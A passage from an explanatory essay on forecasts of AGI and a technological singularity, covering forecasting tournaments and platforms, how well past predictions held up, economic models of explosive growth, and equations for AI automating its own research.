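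Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that months of argument did not materially change either side's views. Later studies paired sceptical and worried forecasters more closely. Some participants blamed the format, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies to his comments, by which time he had forgotten the subject. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Of the experts, 42 percent had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk seriously. The experts who stayed may therefore have been more open to the idea of rapid change than experts in general.

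The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What panels and platforms forecast in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel that can respond to such events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that collect forecasts from computer scientists, economists and technologists. The panel also includes about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the American public.

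In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the professional. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put the chance at 80 percent. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

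Those dates assume that AGI arrives by 2100, which the experts gave an 80 percent chance. Their overall probability of AGI was therefore 40 percent by 2050 (half of 80 percent) and 60 percent by 2065 (three-quarters of 80 percent), so it reached 50 percent somewhere between those years.

In 2022 the superforecasters gave AGI about a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2050, and their 2026 answers imply at least a 40 percent chance by 2047. The comparison is rough because the definitions and the forecasters differ, but the superforecasters no longer expect AGI later than the experts do.

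The panel's closest question to a singularity uses a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, with electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave AI an 11 percent chance of reaching level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. If a change as great as the rise of humans within 14 years counts as a singularity, these are estimates of one by 2040, and they don't cover the remaining 60 years of the century. Because they are averages, a few very high answers could account for much of each figure.

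Questions that the panel itself will settle can be confusing. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its account of an early one, according to readers' comments on its *Introducing LEAP*, because predicting what panellists will say is different from predicting what will happen.

Metaculus, an online platform, accepts forecasts from anyone and displays the combined result. Its best-known question on AGI is Barnett's (2020) *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The criteria require one unified system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges exchange text, images and sound with it and try to identify it as a machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions in many fields and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. Manifold's question of the same title uses the same criteria.

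The Metaculus median was 4 April 2030 in early 2025. The estimate had moved to October 2033 by October 2025, and in November 2026 it was 15 April 2030. Well-known forecasters changed their minds in a similar pattern. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks several of them and finds that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who changed their estimate between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. They were probably reacting to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

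The criteria may be too hard in some ways and too easy in others. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that robotics lags behind other AI, so a system could do most remote work long before it could build the car the criteria require. But a system could also pass every test without being able to carry out long projects or make discoveries. The article also says that Metaculus forecasters are probably unusually interested in AI.

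In mid-2026, Metaculus users' median forecast was that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after a weaker form of AGI, with the middle half of the forecast running from 8 months to almost 10 years. Their median forecast for growth in world output five years after AGI was 7.4 percent a year, with the middle half between 3.4 and 11.6 percent. That rate would be extraordinary by modern standards, but only a quarter of the rate that counts as explosive. Only 35 people had answered the growth question, compared with 357 for superintelligence, so the two medians may reflect the views of quite different groups.

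### Old predictions that have come due

In his 1965 paper, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Because he hadn't claimed to be certain, the failed prediction is weaker evidence against his judgement than people often suppose. If Good put the probability at 60 percent and a sceptic put it at 10, they gave the actual outcome probabilities of 40 and 90 percent, so it favours the sceptic by a little over two to one.

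Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. Metaculus' estimate for AGI falls just inside his window, so it is too early to call his prediction wrong.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a much larger collection of old forecasts, a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That is soon enough to matter to the forecaster's audience but too far away for anyone to check soon, which suggests that some people chose a convenient date rather than calculating one. They also reported that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, but Grace later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and both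 men agreed with her.

Armstrong and Sotala used the same 95 predictions to test the "Maes–Garreau law", a popular joke that people predict favourable technologies for the last moment at which they could still benefit. In 1993, Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had listed colleagues who predicted that people would one day upload their minds to computers, and the predicted dates tended to fall around each person's seventieth birthday. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern in their data, where many dates fell well before the end of the forecaster's expected life and many well after it. Hope of escaping death therefore doesn't explain the forecasts as a group, though they could still be wrong for other reasons.

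Several teams in the 2022 tournament gave the long record of AI predictions missing their dates as a reason for low forecasts, and one wrote that experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Since then, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### Who has been right since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 tournament questions, out of 172, that have known answers so far. Four of them concerned AI performance. These are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened:

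| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters were further off, although the two groups were almost equally accurate across the 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than actually resulted.

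Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who helped found 80,000 Hours, found the same ranking over a more recent period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, and experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

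Todd included his own forecasts on the Institute's panel. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026. He gave two reasons for errors of this kind. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed the pace would fall partway back to the older trend. Second, he had misread benchmark scores, which typically follow an S-shaped curve, so near the bottom a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10 to 20 percent.

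AI has advanced in mathematics faster than almost everyone expected. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked, AI-found solution to one of them. Todd had given this only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

The missed forecasts may share one cause. If progress sped up in 2024 and most forecasters expected it to slow again, that error would make their forecasts too low on every benchmark, so four missed questions may be little more than one piece of evidence. Some forecasts were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose participants expected a top score of 88 percent on a well-known programming test by the end of 2025. The best result was 81 percent.

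AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less flattering to AI's promoters. By September 2026, it had settled five prominent public predictions and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This conflicts with Todd's finding partly because the methods differ. The Ledger collects the most prominent claims and checks them against a deadline, so it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true. Todd measured how late predictions were, which is more useful for a question about this century.

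Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured delay more formally for *AI 2027*, the scenario that Tallinn supported, by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with the pace the scenario predicted. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and by July, with more data, they had raised this to about 75 percent. A year of the scenario takes about 18 months at 65 percent and 16 months at 75 percent.

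The overall figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The forecasters expected the leading score on the programming test to climb from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 104 percent of the pace their model actually forecast, but at 66 percent of the pace shown in their published graph, which contained an error. AI's contribution to AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, was behind schedule, which they now attribute mainly to having overestimated it at the start.

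The two men were grading their own predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a more favorable score of 75 percent in February, but they thought this was a worse measure. Their organization, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its forecasts to earlier dates again.

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic growth or employment by now, and so far they have been right. However, forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve.

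### From a few years to the end of the century

The tournament's results don't support adopting the views of 2100 held by forecasters who have been right lately. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-range existential risk and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold consistently higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter. These estimates were of catastrophic risks, not of a singularity as such, but there is no obvious reason why forecasting skill would carry over better to one than to the other.

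Short-range success can also come from methods that would fail in a singularity. Individual participants in the tournament did no better than simply predicting no change or extending current trends. Both methods do well in most years but would miss an intelligence explosion. The correct forecasts of slow economic effects have the same weakness, because someone who expected AI never to affect growth would so far have been as accurate as someone who expects the effect to begin in 2035.

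Better forecasters wouldn't solve this problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters outperformed a team of the ten best AI systems by a statistically insignificant margin. But the AI systems earned these scores on questions that resolved quickly, and Alexander thinks researchers still have to learn how much the skill declines on other questions.

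The recent record is much more informative about dates in the next decade than about 2100. A person who learns that superforecasters underestimate AI progress should expect AGI sooner, which could easily double their probability for 2035 but can't raise an 80 percent probability for 2100 by much. The two groups in the 2022 tournament also disagreed about whether very fast economic growth would follow. The superforecasters gave it a 2.75 percent chance and the experts 19 percent, and none of the resolved questions bears on that disagreement.

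The tournament's next set of forecasts can be checked in 2030. The five AI experts gave a 9 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one.

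## What economic history says about accelerating growth

Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about the prospect of very fast economic growth. One argument for expecting it doesn't depend on any view about how AI works. Over the past 12,000 years, the world economy has tended to grow faster as it became larger. If that tendency resumes, explosive growth could be only decades away.

### An equation with a deadline

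Let Y stand for world output. The following equation describes growth that speeds up with size, and the number B controls how strongly:

dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

Here dY/dt is the speed at which output rises, and s is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, sY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes. Each doubling of output makes growth 46 percent faster if B is 0.55, but only 7 percent faster if B is 0.1.

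Integrating the equation gives Y^(−B) = Y₀^(−B) − Bst, where Y₀ is output today and t is the number of years from now. The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero when t equals 1/(BsY₀^B). At that moment Y is infinite. Since sY₀^B is today's growth rate, the number of years left is

1/(B × current growth rate)

The world economy grows by about 3 percent a year. If the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power B, and B is 0.55, output would become infinite in 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years, compared with about 333 years if B is 0.1.

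The equation also gives a date for explosive growth. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity, so it reaches ten times today's rate when nine-tenths of that time has passed. That is 55 years from now in the first case and 300 in the second. For growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2100, B has to be at least about 0.4. Its value can only be estimated from historical data.

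### Curves and steps

The best-known early attempt used population instead of output. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of population estimates. They jokingly projected that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that passed last month. The growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman recounts in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

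The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation for the curve in 1993. More people have more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, and for most of history better technology meant more food and so more people. A larger population should then grow faster. Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. According to a reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, the fit was good until perhaps two centuries ago, when people stopped having more children as their incomes rose, and Kremer adjusted his model accordingly.

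Kremer also compared five regions that had developed in isolation. Their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE matches their ranking by technology in 1500 CE, which would happen by chance one time in 120. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, counts this as evidence that larger populations produce faster progress. But he points out that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, and five regions are too few to separate the two explanations.

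Robin Hanson, another economist, described the same history in 2000 as a series of jumps. He was the first to study output over such a long period, and he fitted it with three modes of steady exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each was roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. Another jump of that size would make output double in days or weeks. Hanson thought the pattern only weakly suggested that this could happen within a century. Two jumps are a poor basis for predicting a third, but ruling one out requires a reason to think the jumps have stopped.

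Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, returned to the smooth curve and added random shocks to allow for events such as plagues and wars. His data ran from 10,000 BCE, when about 4 million people living at subsistence level produced $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion. He simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point, and actual output mostly stayed between their 40th and 60th percentiles. When he ran the model forward from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years. According to Davidson, the model's median date for the first year of 30 percent growth is 2043.

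The margin of 16 years doesn't include the chance that the equation is wrong, and the recent data suggest that it is. Roodman's fitted curve has a B of about 0.55, which gave 61 years in the calculation above, but his date was only 28 years away. The two differ because a smooth curve with that B that reaches infinity in 2047 would be growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, and the real economy was growing at little more than half that rate. Roodman tested for this kind of error by fitting the model to earlier data and predicting each later point. Output was far higher than predicted in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and lower than predicted at all four points since 1990. The nineteenth century looks more like one of Hanson's jumps than part of a smooth curve.

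The ancient figures are also very unreliable. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates many researchers use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so the early output figures are little more than population estimates multiplied by a constant income. Roodman's first two data points are 5,000 years apart. In a shorter article, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE. The ancient economy clearly grew much more slowly than the modern one, but the data can't show whether growth rose smoothly in between. Without a smooth rise, there is no reliable value of B to project forward.

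### Why growth stopped accelerating

The growth rate of world output stopped rising around 1960. Davidson argues that it stopped because the feedback Kremer described had broken down. From about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. New ideas still made people richer, but they no longer led to a larger population that would produce more ideas. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year ever since. World growth continued to rise until 1960 because poorer countries were catching up.

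Ideas have also become harder to find, so each 1 percent improvement in technology takes more research than the last. So far, growth in the number of researchers has made up for this. If population growth slows as the United Nations projects, the number of researchers will grow more slowly too, and so will incomes. Davidson gives at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 growth will have slowed so much that the world economy takes about 50 years to double.

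Davidson thought it unlikely that the growing difficulty of finding ideas was enough to end the acceleration by itself. In the growth models he examined, output would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if population had kept rising with it, even with ideas becoming harder to find at the rate economists have measured. He was about 75 percent confident that population growth ultimately explains the recent steady growth in incomes.

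If he is right, the process behind the old curve has stopped, and extending the curve to 2047 makes sense only if something restarts that process.

### Machines as a new supply of workers

AI could restart accelerating growth by allowing investment to produce labour. A billion new laptops would make many people more productive, but after ten billion, another billion would add almost nothing because nobody would be free to use them. If the same money could also buy AI systems that use laptops as well as people do, the shortage of workers would disappear. More output would fund more AI systems, which would generate more ideas and increase output further.

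Roodman uses an example to show why growth accelerates. An economy has one unit each of labour, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, so over the next generation each input rises by four units, from two to six. Tripling all four multiplies output by nine, to 36, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

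Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how strong the feedback has to be for growth to accelerate. If investment doubled the number of workers and machines while technology stayed the same, output should roughly double, because the economy could build a second copy of every factory. Using a standard estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, they calculated that growth would still accelerate if output rose by only about 60 percent. Shortages of land or energy could therefore limit output to some extent without preventing acceleration.

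They also found that growth could be explosive without technological progress, provided AI workers are cheap. By one estimate, a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. At 2023 prices, matching it would cost about $15,000 per worker, and an economy that reinvested a fifth of its output could then grow by more than 30 percent a year. But matching the brain might take ten times as much computing power. Each worker would then cost $150,000, and the economy would have to reinvest all its output to grow as fast. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the robots needed for physical work, and a single spot-welding robot cost around $100,000.

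### Tasks that stay slow

These results assume that AI can do nearly everything. If it can't, the tasks it can't do may limit economic growth, however productive the automated ones become. The economist William Baumol noticed that when an industry's productivity rises quickly, its products become cheaper and often take a shrinking share of spending, while industries with slow productivity growth, such as live performance, take a growing share. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors built this effect into a model of AI and showed that an economy could automate almost everything and still grow at an ordinary rate.

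Erdil and Besiroglu accept the mechanism but argue that it still allows an enormous one-off rise in output. Let f be the share of tasks that people still have to do, and let σ measure how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Lower values of σ mean worse bottlenecks, and estimates for replacing labour with capital in the United States run from about 0.45 to 0.87. If the automated tasks become almost free and all workers move to the remaining ones, output is multiplied by (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). With f at 10 percent and σ at 0.5, output rises by a factor of 10², or a hundredfold.

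The increase counts as explosive growth only if it happens quickly enough. The table gives the longest period over which growth would average 30 percent a year:

| Tasks left to people | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.5) | Longest period | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.33) | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 23 years | 89 | 17 years |
| 10% | 100 | 18 years | 32 | 13 years |
| 25% | 16 | 11 years | 8 | 8 years |

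Even a hundredfold increase averages only 12 percent a year over 40 years. Bottlenecks might therefore prevent explosive growth but still allow an economic transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. The formula also assumes practically unlimited machine labour. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force.

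They doubt, though, that the effects of automation would be spread evenly over time. If machines take over tasks at a steady pace, growth is slow at first and becomes extremely fast near the end, because the last tasks hold everything else back. This happens only if all tasks can eventually be automated. People may always want a human carer or prefer to watch humans play chess, and laws could reserve some work for people. Erdil and Besiroglu thought such preferences would cover 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks, but that is a guess about a very unfamiliar economy.

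Land and energy are less likely to limit growth early. By their figures, the sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up land cover only about 1.5 percent of the habitable surface. Even if land use had to grow in proportion to output, output could grow almost a hundredfold before land ran out. At 30 percent growth a year, that would take less than 20 years, so these limits would end explosive growth fairly soon but wouldn't prevent it.

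### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect automation to be slow for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. Similarly, they argue, a better AI model has little economic effect until companies build useful products from it, people learn to use them, and organizations change the way they work. Each step is limited by how fast people and institutions can adapt, especially where mistakes could be dangerous.

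Davidson dates the electrification of Britain and the United States to 1880–1950. Under explosive growth, the same change would have to happen in seven years. Early figures for AI adoption are closer to the slower pattern. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only 5.7 percent of American working hours involved generative AI by mid-2025, up from 4.1 percent in late 2024, and about 13 percent of working-age adults used it every day.

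The comparison with electricity is weakest for the technology that the growth models assume, which is an AI that can do any job. Such an AI could redesign the factory, train the staff or start a competing firm, which an electric motor couldn't do. A company that adapted slowly might lose its customers to one that had used AI from the beginning. Governments could still slow adoption, but they would have to resist huge economic and military incentives. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain tried from the 1780s to the 1840s to stop its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, but smugglers defeated the ban.

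Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong reason to doubt explosive growth in the next ten or twenty years. It is a weaker reason to doubt it by 2100, because electrification took less time than the 74 years left in the century. But a slow transition also means lower annual growth. A hundredfold increase in output over 70 years would average under 7 percent a year.

### Nordhaus's search for warning signs

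If explosive growth were approaching, economic statistics might give some warning. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, looked for such signs in American data. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20 percent a year, and argued that fast-improving computers could cause one only if businesses could easily substitute "information capital", such as computers and software, for labour and other inputs. In one simulation, labour stayed constant, capital became 10 percent more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution was 1.25. Growth rose beyond the range of the chart after about 70 years. With an elasticity below one, improvements in computing would eventually stop contributing to growth.

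Nordhaus derived five signs from this model and added a check for productivity gains that official statistics might miss:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | American data |
|---|---|
| Capital substitutes easily for labour (σ above one) | Ambiguous, with σ close to one |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1 percent a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital takes a rising share of income | Yes, by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
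| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No: the ratio fell slowly |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Hidden gains from computing raise productivity in other industries | No |

He projected the two positive trends forward. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passed 80 percent. If the recent trend continued, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than another century to reach the same share. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

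A straight-line projection is an odd way to date an event that comes about through acceleration in Nordhaus's own model. An economist living early in his 70-year simulation would probably have projected a date that was much too late. Davidson takes the results as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about two decades, but thinks they provide little evidence about later decades. The data also end in 2015, before the recent advances in AI.

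Newer figures are slightly more favourable. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that American productivity rose by about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks companies are beginning to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. However, one good year is weak evidence of acceleration, and AI is not the only possible cause. For AI alone to explain the extra growth, the 5.7 percent of working hours that involved generative AI would have had to become about 23 percent more productive within the year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now tracks Nordhaus's six indicators. It warns that positive readings would be consistent with an approach to explosive growth but would not prove it.

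### From models to probabilities

Davidson estimated a more than 10 percent chance that growth would exceed 30 percent in some year by 2100. He gave a more than 30 percent chance that AI able to replace human workers would arrive in time, and a more than one in three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. His estimate for AI is higher than his prior of 20 percent for human-level AI by 2100, partly because a colleague's estimate based on the computing power of the brain was about 80 percent. His estimate for explosive growth is lower than the growth models alone imply, because he allowed for bottlenecks the models leave out.

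Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about even, but they state this in two ways. Their introduction gives even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century, while their conclusion gives even odds of explosive growth on the condition that AI can do nearly all work. If such AI has an 80 percent chance of arriving, the second version implies an overall chance of 40 percent. They call any conditional estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low. The 2022 superforecasters were well below that, with answers that implied a chance of about 4 percent even for growth of 15 percent.

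Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections and judged five "unlikely" and four "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. If "unlikely" meant 15 percent and "very unlikely" 5 percent, and the objections were independent, the chance that all nine failed would be only 36 percent. But they argue that the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For instance, if AI is very good at solving problems, it will help remove several bottlenecks at once. This raises the chance that all nine fail, so even odds of that happening are compatible with their judgements of the individual objections.

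Most economists don't expect such an acceleration. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find on growth to 2100, every expert was 90 percent confident that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average. The experts were told about growth since 1900 but not about the longer acceleration, and they weren't asked about advanced AI.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about AI directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. Participants also said what they would expect if AI progress was "rapid", meaning that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this a 14 percent chance on average. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth in the late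 2040s. The range runs from the median low forecast, which participants thought growth had a 10 percent chance of falling below, to the median high forecast, which they thought it had a 10 percent chance of exceeding:

| Group | Expected growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Range if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
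| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The typical economist therefore thinks that even if machines surpass people at most tasks by 2030, the American economy will probably grow no faster twenty years later than it did after the Second World War. Either the growth models leave out something that reduces growth roughly tenfold, or the economists are relying too heavily on past experience. A few participants forecast growth well above 10 percent, which the medians don't show. Only about 3 percent of the invited experts completed the survey. Its forecasts stop at 2050, so they don't give a probability of explosive growth by 2100.

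Economists' models vary even more than the forecasts. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a model by Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year. Acemoglu calculated the effect of the AI adoption he thought realistic in the near term, while Korinek assumed human-level AI, so both could be right under their own assumptions.

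Investment is another sign of what people expect. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend about twice as much in 2026. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculated in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending projected through 2027. This figure reflects what the firms are betting on, and they could be wrong. It also covers only one sector, so the bet could pay off without explosive growth across the economy.

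Respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey disagree about the economy mostly because they expect different economic effects from equally capable AI. Different expectations about AI progress explain only a minor part of the disagreement.

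## Models of AI improving AI

Most AI research happens on computers, so it faces fewer of the obstacles that slow change in the wider economy. That makes it a likely place for Good's feedback loop to begin. In the past few years, several groups have modeled this loop using equations that economists had already developed for research that builds on its own results. In the simplest models, a single number determines whether progress speeds up or fades.

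### How the loop works

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, the research group where Davidson now works, explains the loop with a toy model. A fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers.

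The next doubling takes more papers because the easy ideas have already been found. If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third takes four and a half, the researchers finish the second in 1.5 months and the third in just over one. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up in the second because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed grows by a smaller factor.

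Forethought holds hardware fixed to test whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion. In practice, companies would keep buying chips, which would speed up the feedback loop.

The research workforce would also jump at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction.

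This assumes that an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's models. Forethought also considers a less favourable case, in which the first such systems have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, and of more people as the software became more efficient. Forethought assumes that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and roughly guesses that it would double every month or two once AI did all the research.

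### The equation behind it

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do with it. The usual equation, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general, is

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here E is the amount of research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment, and is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

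Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to A. Twice as good software means twice as much research. Replacing E with A gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

The returns to research, r, is the ratio λ/β. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort, so we can estimate it from the history of human research, before AI takes over that research.

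Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or 1.07, and the next doubling takes about 7 percent less time. If the first takes one unit of time, all of them together take

1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1/(1 − 0.933) ≈ 15 units

If the first doubling takes six months, software would become infinitely good after about seven and a half years. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 11 percent longer than the one before, so the tenth takes about 15 months.

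The acceleration in the first case can't continue forever, because a fixed set of computers performs a fixed number of operations per second and any piece of research needs some minimum number of operations. Suppose the best possible software is a million times more efficient than the software that started the loop. Reaching it would take about 20 doublings, after which progress would be only four times as fast as at the start. If there is room for only a thousandfold improvement, progress would never get much beyond twice its initial speed. In practice it would start slowing earlier, as the remaining improvements became scarce. So although the equation allows an explosion when r is slightly above 1, that doesn't make a dramatic one likely.

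Software could still improve quickly if r is below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each later doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Forethought compares this, very roughly, to a year of recent AI progress from better software, better chips and more spending combined. This improvement would come when AI could already replace AI researchers.

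### Estimates of r

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts each gain in strength into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures effort by the number of tests. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Because the threshold of 1 is only a little over one standard error away, the paper calls this weak evidence against an explosion.

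For other kinds of software they had much less to work with. In four fields they had an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing papers, which amounts to a single data point for each. They combined it with a broad prior. All four central estimates came out above 1, but none significantly so. The table adds some comparisons, most of them from Forethought:

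| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| United States economy as a whole | 0.25–0.32 |
| Chess program | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |
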